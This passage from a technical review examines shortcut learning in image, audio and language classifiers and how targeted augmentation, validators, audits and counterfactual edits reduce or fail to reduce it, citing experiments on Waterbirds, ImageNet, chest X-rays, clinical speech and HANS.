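Protecting the object in an image can make the shortcut harder to change, as Alavi found when comparing editors on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. InstructPix2Pix, which redraws a whole image according to an instruction, altered the bird or car in 75 to 81% of edits. A vision-language model served as a validator to filter the edits, but 39 to 81% of those it accepted had an altered object, though not necessarily one of a different class. When Alavi masked the object and used another diffusion model to repaint only the rest, none of the accepted edits had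 an altered object, but many had the wrong background. On Waterbirds, the validator classified 92.5% of the edits as carried out, but a separate detector found the intended background in only 53% of those the validator accepted.

Validators are least reliable when another system is trained to produce edits they accept. Alavi also trained a network to find edits that change a classifier's predictions, with CLIP as the validator. On pictures of cats and dogs, the network learned to cover most of the image with a striped pattern, and CLIP still accepted about three-quarters of these edits. CLIP also relied on the shortcuts. When it was used to classify the birds with watermarks, its worst-group accuracy was 73.6%. Training a classifier on the accepted edits never improved worst-group accuracy by more than the variation between runs.

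### How many false accepts are too many?

Alavi's linear model gives a limit for the share of false accepts. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label with probability p, and a share δ of the edited training images are false accepts, in which the core feature points to the wrong class. Its agreement with the label falls to

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − (2p − 1)δ

The classifier gets every group right, apart from images whose core feature is itself misleading, only if the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts together. Let c be the agreement with the label of a single shortcut as strong as all of them combined. If only one shortcut is uncovered, c is just its own agreement, and if none is, c is 0.5. The core feature wins when p − (2p − 1)δ is greater than c, so the false-accept rate must stay below

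δ* = (p − c) / (2p − 1)

If the core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and every shortcut is covered, the limit on false accepts is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.9 = 50%. No other cue then predicts the label, so the classifier follows the core feature as long as that feature is right more often than wrong. If one shortcut with 90% agreement is left uncovered, the limit drops to (0.95 − 0.9)/0.9, or about 5.6%. If the uncovered shortcut has 95% agreement, the limit is zero.

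The max-margin version of the model is even more sensitive to false accepts. Suppose a waterbird's shape contributes 3, an uncovered watermark contributes 4, and both always match the label in the original data. A false accept then has a shape of −3 and a watermark of 4 but keeps the label "waterbird". Any weight on the shape lowers the margin on either the original image or the false accept, so the best solution puts all the weight on the watermark. In a simulation of this kind, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This result requires the watermark to match the label in every training example, and an ℓ2 penalty makes the classifier less sensitive to false accepts.

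Alavi tested the prediction by training a ResNet-50 on the watermarked bird images, where the background matched the label in 95% of images and the watermark matched it in 90%. The false accepts were images with a bird of the other class pasted in. When exact edits randomised only the background, worst-group accuracy was 93.4% with no false accepts and 63.4% when 5% of the edited images were false accepts. Standard training without edits reached 66.5%, so the false accepts cancelled the whole benefit. Training until the network fitted every edited image lowered accuracy further, to 47.2%.

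The limits Alavi calculated beforehand, 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, were too high. They assumed the classes were equally common, but only 21% of these images showed the rarer class. When false accepts weaken the core feature, a classifier can fall back on predicting the more common class. Correcting for this gives limits of 3% and 21%, which fit the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing them. In the cat-and-dog experiment with four artificial shortcuts, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp threshold. With all four covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% at a false-accept rate of 30%. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding what makes training fragile than for setting a safe limit for a real network.

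Some methods add a penalty when the network gives different predictions for an image and its edited copy. This penalty can make false accepts more harmful. If the copy shows another bird, the penalty trains the network to ignore the difference between the two birds. With 10% false accepts among the birds with watermarks, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

### Generated edits compared with exact ones

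Alavi's full pipeline starts by comparing images that a standard network misclassifies, or barely gets right, with those it classifies most confidently. Language models use the differences to guess which cues the network relies on, such as "a seaside setting". The editor then adds or removes each cue. The pipeline keeps a guess only if this changes the network's scores more than control edits such as repainting the same region with similar content. It then retrains the network on edited images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over repeated runs.

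| Benchmark | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair, with gender as the shortcut) | 44.8% | 42.8% | not available |
| Spawrious, one-to-one (dog breeds, with location as the shortcut) | 55.1% | 73.2% | not available |
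| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | not available |

Generated edits improved on standard training in five of the six benchmarks. The largest gain was on UrbanCars, where repainting the background often changed the second object too, but results there ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% between runs. In the same experiments, last-layer retraining reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on UrbanCars, although it needs images with group labels. Generated edits did slightly better than last-layer retraining on both versions of Spawrious.

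The generative editor seems to be the main reason generated edits do worse than exact edits. When Alavi kept the automatic guesses but carried them out with exact edits, worst-group accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, about the same as with a hand-written list. With the generative editor, only 14 to 43% of accepted edits changed the true background. This range somewhat understates the editor's ability, since some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, did not call for a new background. Damage to the object can't explain the gap, because a check against object outlines found damage in only one of 6,922 accepted test edits.

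In CelebA, the shortcut (apparent gender) is hard to change without also changing the core feature (hair colour), and the validator accepted only 13 to 25% of the edits. In one run, the pipeline discarded the direct gender edit because 11 of the 33 edits checked seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person. It continued with edits to beards and a sports stadium, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. In the other two runs, it rejected every proposed edit and returned the standard network, so the average in the table combines one harmful repair with two unchanged networks.

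### Checking a sample of the edits

An audit estimates the false-accept rate from a random sample. Alavi's pipeline checks 50 accepted edits of each kind and calculates the highest rate that is consistent with the number of bad ones at 95% confidence. If none of n edits is bad, this upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or 5.8% for 50 edits. That is just above the 5.6% limit in the earlier example, which would take 53 clean edits to satisfy. A limit of 3% would take 99. The pipeline discards a kind of edit if the bound exceeds 15%, so it would keep one with three bad edits in 50. That may be safe when the edits cover every shortcut but is too lenient when they do not.

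To test the audit, Alavi planted a kind of edit that always swapped the bird and simulated a validator that let 10% of the swaps through. All 50 sampled swaps were bad, so the audit rejected them, and worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the audit. In the experiment with four artificial shortcuts, it was 71.3% with the audit and 60.8% without it.

An audit can also correct a measurement of reliance. If the flip rate on accepted edits is 2% and the audit's upper bound on the share of invalid edits is 5.8%, the flip rate on valid edits is at most 0.02/(1 − 0.058), or about 2.1%, before allowing for sampling error in the flip rate. This limit applies only to the kind of edits that the validator accepts. If a validator rejected every edit that changes a prediction, the measured flip rate would be 0% for any network, even one that relied heavily on the shortcut.

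Alavi used no human auditors. A person could judge 50 pairs of bird photographs in a few minutes, but tissue slides would need an expert. Where exact answers were unavailable, other AI models did the checking, and they also make mistakes. Alavi replaced the judge it had first planned to use because that model flagged 2 to 14% of unedited images as damaged, which would have led the pipeline to discard good edits. The whole procedure took 10 to 50 times as much computing as using exact edits, but the amount was still modest. Generating the edited training sets took between 2 and 14 hours per dataset on one graphics processor.

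Alavi's audit checks only for damage, so a set of edits that changed nothing would pass. Whoever checks the 50 pairs could also record how often the shortcut changed, with almost no extra work. On Waterbirds, only about a fifth of the accepted edits changed the background, so a person would probably have noticed the problem before any retraining.

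## What happens when the shortcut is invisible or spread over the whole input?

Designing an augmentation to counter a shortcut is hard when people can't see the shortcut or cut it out. If a classifier uses a lake in the background to identify a bird, an editor can replace the lake and keep the bird. But the traces left by a camera, scanner or microphone run through the whole image or recording, mixed with the evidence for the label. People may not know which edit would randomise these traces, and an edit strong enough to erase them may also erase the core feature.

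Shortcuts in medical images can be invisible or spread over the whole image. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that clinicians generally can't find the features that reveal it. Signs of disease are also often small and faint. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) warn in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that random edits may hide those signs without systematically targeting the shortcut.

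The linear model from earlier shows why obscuring both cues equally doesn't help. In that model, the core feature agreed with the label in 90% of images and the shortcut in 95%, and randomising only the shortcut in half the images was enough for the core feature to outweigh it. Suppose instead that a blur makes each cue unreadable in half the images, independently of the other. The core feature then agrees with the label in 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 70% of images and the shortcut in 72.5%. Their weights are 0.85 and 0.97, so the classifier still follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree.

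### Traces of the camera and of image processing

An invisible cue can still be easy to randomise if someone knows about it. JPEG compression, for example, shrinks image files by discarding detail that people rarely notice, and anyone can recompress a photograph at a random setting. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces left in images by JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the camera itself.

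They first measured how well a linear probe could predict each property from a network's frozen features. They then measured how much the property interfered with recognising objects, using a classifier that labels a test image by its most similar training images. In one arrangement, the test image shared its compression setting with training images of its own class, and in the other, with images of all the other classes. The difference in accuracy between the two, called the "distraction", is close to a direct measure of reliance because only the processing changes. For cameras, they searched for a matching picture taken with a different type of camera from the query's. They compared how often the search succeeded when the wrong answers came from the query's type of camera and when they came from a different type.

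Such traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test the effect of such correlations, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and varied how strongly the setting correlated with the class. As the correlation grew stronger, distraction rose and accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. The networks also became better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, although only the JPEG setting had been correlated with the class. Choosing the setting at random is in effect a targeted augmentation, and it worked here. A probe could then identify the setting only slightly better than chance, and less well than in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

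They also tested generic augmentation on ordinary ImageNet. The baseline ResNet-50 already used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits, during training. The table shows the results of adding colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur, and of fitting a linear layer after training to hide the JPEG setting.

| Training | JPEG setting read correctly (chance: 16.7%) | Distraction from JPEG (points) | From resizing | From camera type | ImageNet accuracy |
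|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| With extra augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| With the extra layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| With both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The extra augmentation roughly halved the distraction from all three sources and lowered accuracy by about one point. It had a smaller effect on what the network encoded. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions, rose from 34.5% to 37.7%, though colour jitter and greyscale could have helped there for reasons unrelated to cameras.

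Stojnić and colleagues contrast their results with the Whac-A-Mole pattern, since reducing sensitivity to one trace also reduced sensitivity to others. A likely reason is that these traces all affect fine detail, so one edit disturbs several of them, whereas a background and a fireplug share no such feature. The natural correlations in ImageNet are weak, and even the baseline lost only a few points between the most helpful and the most misleading arrangement. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same edits would be enough against a strong correlation.

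Networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs, even though the generated images were all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. The generator may have reproduced traces of compression and resizing from its own training data. Replacing a lake with a generated forest could therefore add new low-level cues that a person inspecting the image would miss.

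### Frequency shortcuts

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, represent large areas of light and dark, while narrow ones represent fine texture. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for such sets of frequencies with dominant frequency maps. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. The map for that class keeps the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. They then filtered every test image, of every class, to keep only those frequencies. If the network still recognises zebras when given only the frequencies in the zebra map, but also labels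 many other images "zebra", those frequencies work as a shortcut.

They tested three augmentations with ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes. AutoAugment applies combinations of edits that an automatic search selected for accuracy. The last row uses repainted images like those of Geirhos and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the share of that class's filtered images that the network recognised, and the second is the share of other filtered images that it wrongly assigned to that class.

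| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| Repainted images | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |

All three augmentations weakened the shortcut for zebras, but AugMix strengthened the one for ships. Repainting almost eliminated both but created a new shortcut for Siamese cats. The frequencies used in the cat shortcut mostly carry shape, which repainting preserves, so even a bias towards shape can be a shortcut. AutoAugment did best on this test, but networks trained with it were 86% accurate on unfiltered images, compared with 92% for standard training.

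The low figures may be too optimistic, because the search can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for whole sets of frequencies at once. For a standard ResNet-18 on the same ten classes, they found sets that were enough to recognise 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen, compared with 8% and 2% for the frequencies found by the older method. AutoAugment might therefore have left shortcuts that the first search missed. As with background-only images, success on filtered images proves only that the network can use the cue.

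DFM-X turns the maps into an augmentation. Wang, Brune and colleagues, in *DFM-X*, computed a map for each class from an already trained ResNet-18, then used the maps to filter a random share of the images when training new networks. An image x of one class keeps only the dominant frequencies of a different class k:

x̂ = F⁻¹[F(x) ⊙ Mₖ]

Here F is the Fourier transform, Mₖ is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ is pointwise multiplication. The filtered image keeps its original label, so an image labeled "truck" might contain only the frequencies that had identified frogs. This makes those frequencies less specific to frogs.

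On CIFAR-10, filtering half the images left a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images at 92.1%. Accuracy on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog rose from 77.5% to 81.4%. AugMix alone reached 83.5%, and combining it with filtering reached 84.6%. DFM-X also improved accuracy against adversarial attacks, which add small pixel changes designed to cause errors. Against one standard attack of medium strength, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.9%.

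None of these tests measured reliance on frequency shortcuts, and better robustness is poor evidence that this reliance fell. In the 2025 study of ImageNet networks, Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted and attacked images, the networks generally did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes. Corruptions and attacks leave much of the texture in place, so a network can still use a texture shortcut. The networks did worse on the same classes in paintings and cartoons, where the texture is different. A direct test of DFM-X would involve computing new maps for the augmented network and repeating the filtering, since the old maps would miss any shortcut the network had switched to.

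Another weakness of a fixed set of maps is that it describes an earlier network. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead use the gradients of the network in training to find the frequencies it currently depends on, then disturb those frequencies. They motivate the method by claiming that earlier augmentations, including AugMix, cause networks to learn more frequency shortcuts. The table above supports a weaker claim, since AugMix increased reliance on one shortcut and reduced reliance on two.

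### Hospitals and scanners

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that COVID-19 detectors did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The positive and negative X-rays in the training data came largely from different collections. Cropping out text markers would not solve this problem, because equipment and processing can also differ between collections.

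*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers for fluid around the lungs, trained on data in which researchers had deliberately correlated the diagnosis with the X-ray view. The study compared three ways of doubling the training set: repeating images, applying conventional random edits, and adding copies that a generative model had redrawn in the other view. The redrawn copies reduced reliance on the view without making the classifier worse at detecting disease. Flips, small shifts and colour changes don't change the view, so they can't break its link to the diagnosis.

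The test was well designed because it measured how often predictions changed when a second, independent generator altered the view, so a network could not score well merely by getting used to the first generator's images. The share of predictions that changed rose with the strength of the correlation in training, while the share changed by ordinary random edits stayed flat. But a view is easy to name, and a generator can learn to change it from labelled examples. Using the same approach for differences between scanners or hospitals would need images labelled by scanner or hospital.

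*RoentMod* (2025) tested generated edits against a different shortcut, the tendency of some findings to occur together. It added one abnormality at a time to real chest X-rays and trained a network on the real and edited scans. This largely corrected the shortcuts tested, but the network still predicted pneumonia too often on scans with an added lung mass. The network also tended to miss findings when another was present. Each edited scan had gained only one abnormality, so the network learned to associate one finding with the absence of others.

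Boland and colleagues planted shortcuts in medical images, some confined to one place and others spread out, and tested generic augmentation only as a baseline. Training a network to imitate a second one, which had learned from a small, carefully balanced dataset, consistently beat the augmentation methods, but it requires some data without the shortcut. They also cite Ahmed and others (2022), who reduced the influence of biases on pneumonia detection by combining normalisation, cropping to the lungs and rotation. Cropping removes cues outside the lungs and normalisation evens out brightness, so the improvement may not be due to augmentation.

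The most direct test of a hospital shortcut covered here is the tissue-slide experiment by Bender and colleagues, whose counterexamples raised accuracy. Achara and colleagues instead try to locate the cue by comparing the regions that matter to a disease classifier with those that matter to a network that predicts the patient's sex. The overlap can suggest a region to edit only if it is concentrated in one place rather than spread over the whole image. They did not test augmentation.

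### Recording conditions in clinical speech

Researchers also train classifiers to detect illness from speech. In one collection of recordings, earlier researchers had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, checked five other collections. They cut out everything a speech detector marked as speech, joined the remaining silence and trained a classifier on it. The table gives their F1 scores using features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 is perfect.

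| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Silence did as well as speech in three of the five. But the depression result is weaker than it seems, because only 24% of those participants were depressed, and a classifier that never predicted depression would score about 0.66. TORGO has 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. Silence may also contain breathing or faint speech that the detector missed, and Jouaiti and Ma don't claim that recording conditions explain all of the performance.

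Their audit mainly measures what the data contain. If a classifier trained on silence can predict the label, then silence carries information about the label, but a classifier trained on full recordings could still rely on speech. One could test this by swapping the background noise between patients and healthy speakers and counting how many predictions change.

Jouaiti and Ma mention augmentation as a possible remedy but did not test it. They tried to remove the cues instead. Removing noise lowered the classifier's score on silence for TORGO, but with another set of acoustic features it raised the score for MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87. Loudness was the most important cue in TORGO, so they set every recording to the same loudness, but the classifier then used other features and scored 0.92 on silence. Randomising loudness would probably fail too, because the recordings evidently differ in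 other ways. Mixing the same range of room noise into both groups might cover more of those differences, although too much noise would mask the speech.

### When every example of a class has the cue

The hardest case is a cue that accompanies every example of a class, such as when all the patients come from one clinic and all the healthy volunteers from another. In the most extreme ImageNet experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, every image in a class had the same JPEG setting. The network's features then grouped images of two classes by compression and almost completely mixed the classes. RandAugment was used throughout and did not prevent this. In a variant, fixing the setting for all images in some classes increased sensitivity to compression more than fixing it for some images in every class.

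When a shortcut always matches the label, reweighting the data can't help because there are no exceptions to upweight, but editing images can create them. In the linear model, such a shortcut has unlimited weight, but randomising it in a share q of the images lowers its agreement with the label to 1 − 0.5q. A core feature with 90% agreement then gets more weight than the shortcut once q exceeds 20%, compared with 11% for a shortcut that starts at 95% agreement.

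That calculation assumes that the network can't distinguish edited images from originals. If recompression or a generator leaves a detectable trace, the network can use the core feature on edited images and the shortcut on the rest, where the shortcut still always predicts the label. Editing every image and choosing the new shortcut value independently of the label prevents this.

When nobody can name the cue, or no edit can change it, the missing examples have to come from new recordings. Even a few healthy volunteers recorded at the patients' clinic would reveal whether a classifier had learned to recognise the clinic. It is better to record both groups in the same way from the start. The NeuroVoz protocol used the same equipment and conditions for everyone, yet classifiers given only silence still scored between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the features, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.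 With only about 22 speakers in the test set, some of that difference could be chance, but it is reason enough to run the silence test even on carefully collected data.

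## Does augmentation remove shortcuts from models of language?

Augmentation can remove a text shortcut when the added examples directly contradict it, but the improvement often doesn't carry over to sentences structured differently from those examples. Text is also hard to edit without changing its meaning, because adding or deleting a single word, such as "not", can reverse what a sentence says. Photographs can be easier to edit; for example, someone can replace the lake behind a bird without altering the bird.

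Much of the research uses natural language inference. A model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (means that it must be true), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the student" entails "The student thanked the lawyer". A model could get this right by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It would then give the same answer for the premise "The student was thanked by the lawyer", which has the same words but reverses who thanked whom. Word overlap is the shortcut here, and who did what to whom is the core feature.

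### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this shortcut in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. Among pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. A model may not learn much even from these exceptions, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut, by predicting "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated.

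They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In some, the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise. For example, "The nurse near the driver waved" contains "the driver waved" but does not entail it. In others, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "the bank closed" in "If the bank closed, the guard left".

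The premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of the pairs. A model that relies entirely on word overlap therefore gets 100% on that half and 0% on the other, which is 50% overall, so a score of 59% is only nine points above what word overlap alone achieves.

The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI all came close to this pattern. They were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment", but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it was not. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object. Earlier research suggested that BERT's features distinguish the two, so it had probably encoded the core feature without using it for this task. Crowd workers scored about the same on both halves of the test (75% and 77%), so its difficulty doesn't explain the models' failures.

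Augmentation seemed at first to work well. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8%, and retrained the models. The retrained models all did very well on HANS, except that one that ignores word order still failed where word order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (84.4% compared with 84.1%), but two of the weaker models lost 3 and 6 points.

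The models could have achieved this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates withheld. BERT handled some of the withheld types, such as sentences that begin with an adverb like "certainly" or "probably". But when they withheld the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis and kept the passives that don't, BERT got 0% on the withheld ones. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis, a new shortcut that came from the augmentation. On an independent set of sentences that make comparisons, augmentation improved BERT's accuracy a lot on short sentences but only modestly on long ones.

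### Unlearning the shortcut without learning the core feature

*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) used toy tasks to study when counterexamples lead a model to the core feature and when they only make it abandon the shortcut. The "sentences" were lists of ten numbers, and the shortcut was always the presence of the number 2 in the list. The core feature was one of four rules, which differ in how hard they are for a network to detect. The difficulty figures estimate how many bits it takes to describe the correct answers with a network's help, so a higher figure means a harder rule.

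| Core feature | Example | Difficulty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The original training set had 200,000 lists. Half contained both the core feature and the shortcut and were labelled 1, and the other half contained neither and were labelled 0. Jha and colleagues then added two types of counterexample, up to 100,000 of each. Shortcut-only lists contain a 2 but not the core feature, so they are labelled 0. Core-only lists contain the core feature but no 2, so they are labelled 1. They trained 1,191 small recurrent networks on different combinations, with each network reading a list one number at a time. The test lists used numbers that never appeared in training, so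 a network could not succeed by memorising particular pairs.

Each type of counterexample mostly helped with its own kind of test case. Shortcut-only examples made networks better at rejecting lists that merely contain a 2, but on average had no significant effect on whether the networks recognised the core feature in lists without a 2. This matters in practice because shortcut-only examples are usually easier to write. A template can produce thousands of sentence pairs that share all their words without one entailing the other, whereas a person usually has to write the pairs that have entailment but few shared words.

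Augmentation also often hurt accuracy before it helped. With up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the training data, networks got better at lists with the core feature, but their accuracy on the other lists stayed flat or fell. They had probably started to answer 1 more often when a list had no 2, without learning the core feature. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of list only with more counterexamples. Someone who tested only the kind of list they had added would have seen steady improvement.

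Augmentation helped less when the core feature was harder to learn. When the rule was "contains a 1", networks learned it even if only one list in 10,000 with a 2 broke the link between the 2 and the label. When the rule was "two neighbouring numbers are equal", training on equal numbers of ordinary and shortcut-only lists stopped networks from using the 2 but did not get them to use the rule reliably. This was the hardest rule, and with ten core-only lists or none, no number of shortcut-only lists improved accuracy on core-only cases. These results fit the theory that networks learn easy features first, and they also show that removing an easy feature does not make the hard one easier to learn.

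Jha and colleagues note that their results may not apply to large pretrained models, and that real text has many shortcuts, while their data had only one. The HANS experiment suggests how pretraining could help. BERT had already learned a good deal of grammar before it was fine-tuned on MNLI, so the core feature may have been relatively easy to learn once BERT needed it to fit the training data.

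### Random edits and edits that reverse the label

Generic text augmentation can change an example's meaning, a risk that flipping a photograph usually does not carry. EDA, a popular method, replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. *ABEX* (2024) found that, compared with no augmentation, EDA lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 72.7% on one inference dataset with spurious correlations and from 75.8% to 70.9% on another. This may be because the edits can make labels wrong. For example, swapping "student" and "lawyer" in "The student thanked the lawyer" reverses the meaning but leaves the word overlap unchanged. If the copy keeps its old label, it weakens the core feature's link to the label and preserves the shortcut's.

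People can make more careful edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to change film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to make a different label correct. A worker might turn "a wonderful film with a slow start" into "a dreadful film with a slow start" and change the label from positive to negative. Everything the worker leaves unchanged now appears once with each label. Even if horror films tend to get bad reviews, for example, the word "horror" no longer predicts the label, because it stays in both versions. In principle, such edits can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified.

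But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that natural language inference models trained on a dataset with edited pairs generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data. Joshi and He offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). An edit usually changes only some of the core features, and a model may then fail to learn the rest.

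A calculation in the style of Alavi's linear model illustrates the problem. Suppose a review contains two kinds of core evidence, its adjectives and what the reviewer did, such as watching the film twice. The reviewer's behaviour agrees with the label in 90% of the original reviews. If workers reverse the label by changing only the adjectives, the behaviour stays the same, so it agrees with the label in only 10% of the edited copies. Across originals and copies, the agreement is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%, and the feature's weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The same process that removes shortcuts such as the word "horror" therefore also removes real evidence, because nothing in the data distinguishes the unedited features that were core from those that were not.

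Joshi and He also argue that edits can strengthen correlations already in the data. Suppose "not" appears in 30% of contradictions and 10% of other pairs. The quickest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to add "not", so the word might appear in 60% of the edited contradictions. With equal numbers of original and edited contradictions, 45% of all contradictions would then contain "not", making it a better predictor of "contradiction".

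Edits that change only the shortcut avoid the first problem, but someone has to know what the shortcut is. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to medical notes, where the diagnosis can correlate with which caregiver wrote the note. It used a language model to rewrite notes as if a different caregiver had written them, while keeping the diagnosis. On data where the correlation had changed, this gave higher accuracy than methods that try to learn stable features without edited text. *CoBA* (2025) aims at several biases at once by breaking text into subject–predicate–object triples and modifying selected ones.

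### Twelve kinds of rewrite

Alavi tested whether a broad set of automatic rewrites would reduce reliance on word overlap. Alavi gave a language model 50,000 MNLI pairs with their correct labels and had it rewrite each pair in twelve ways meant to preserve its label. The model was told, for example, to increase or decrease word overlap, add or remove negation, change names, and lengthen or shorten the hypothesis. A separate inference model filtered out rewrites that seemed to have changed the label.

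The table gives results for BERT, averaged over three runs. The figures for the entailment half can be calculated from the other two HANS columns because the halves are equal in size.

| Training | MNLI | HANS overall | HANS, entailment half | HANS, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 59.0% | 98.0% | 20.0% |
| Twelve kinds of rewrite | 84.5% | 64.7% | 97.7% | 31.7% |
| Method designed for the HANS shortcuts | 83.3% | 69.8% | 81.1% | 58.5% |

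The rewrites raised the HANS score by almost six points without meaningfully lowering the MNLI score. But the augmented model still got more than two-thirds of the second half of HANS wrong, so it still relied heavily on overlap. Alavi's comparison also lacks a model trained for the same number of extra steps on unedited pairs, so longer training may explain part of the gain. With a slightly different training objective, the HANS score rose from 59.4% after 4,000 steps on the rewrites to 63.3% after 12,000.

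Poor coverage is a likely reason for the small gain. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were pairs like those in HANS, with complete overlap and no entailment. The language model increased overlap when told to, but it seldom reused every word of the hypothesis while keeping the meaning different. McCoy and colleagues' templates produced thousands of such pairs and had a much larger effect.

The method in the last row trains a simple model on hand-written features that capture the HANS shortcuts. The main model then learns less from examples that the simple model already gets right. The main model did far better on the second half but lost 17 points on the first. This suggests that it had partly stopped treating overlap as a sign of entailment but had not fully learned to interpret the sentences.

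Choosing rewriting instructions by their effect on the model did no better than using all twelve. Three selection methods scored between 62.3% and 62.8% on HANS. One of them, which searched for rewrites that change predictions, first chose the instruction to make the hypothesis longer in every run. That instruction also seemed to produce the most false accepts of the twelve, and training on it alone lowered the HANS score to 56.6%.

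These results come from a small model, and newer models may do better even without augmentation. DeBERTa-v3-base, a stronger pretrained model, scored 77.3% on HANS after standard training and 79.3% with the rewrites. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model that Alavi prompted without training it on MNLI, scored 88.9% on the half of HANS where overlap misleads. This was a single run, and Qwen may have seen similar data in its own training, but the result suggests that much of the reliance on overlap comes from training on MNLI.

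### Finding shortcuts in text and mixing examples

People have to find a shortcut before they can write edits against it, and word overlap is easy to miss because it is a relation between two sentences. When Alavi applied the automatic search for shortcuts to MNLI, it returned mainly differences in style and never word overlap.

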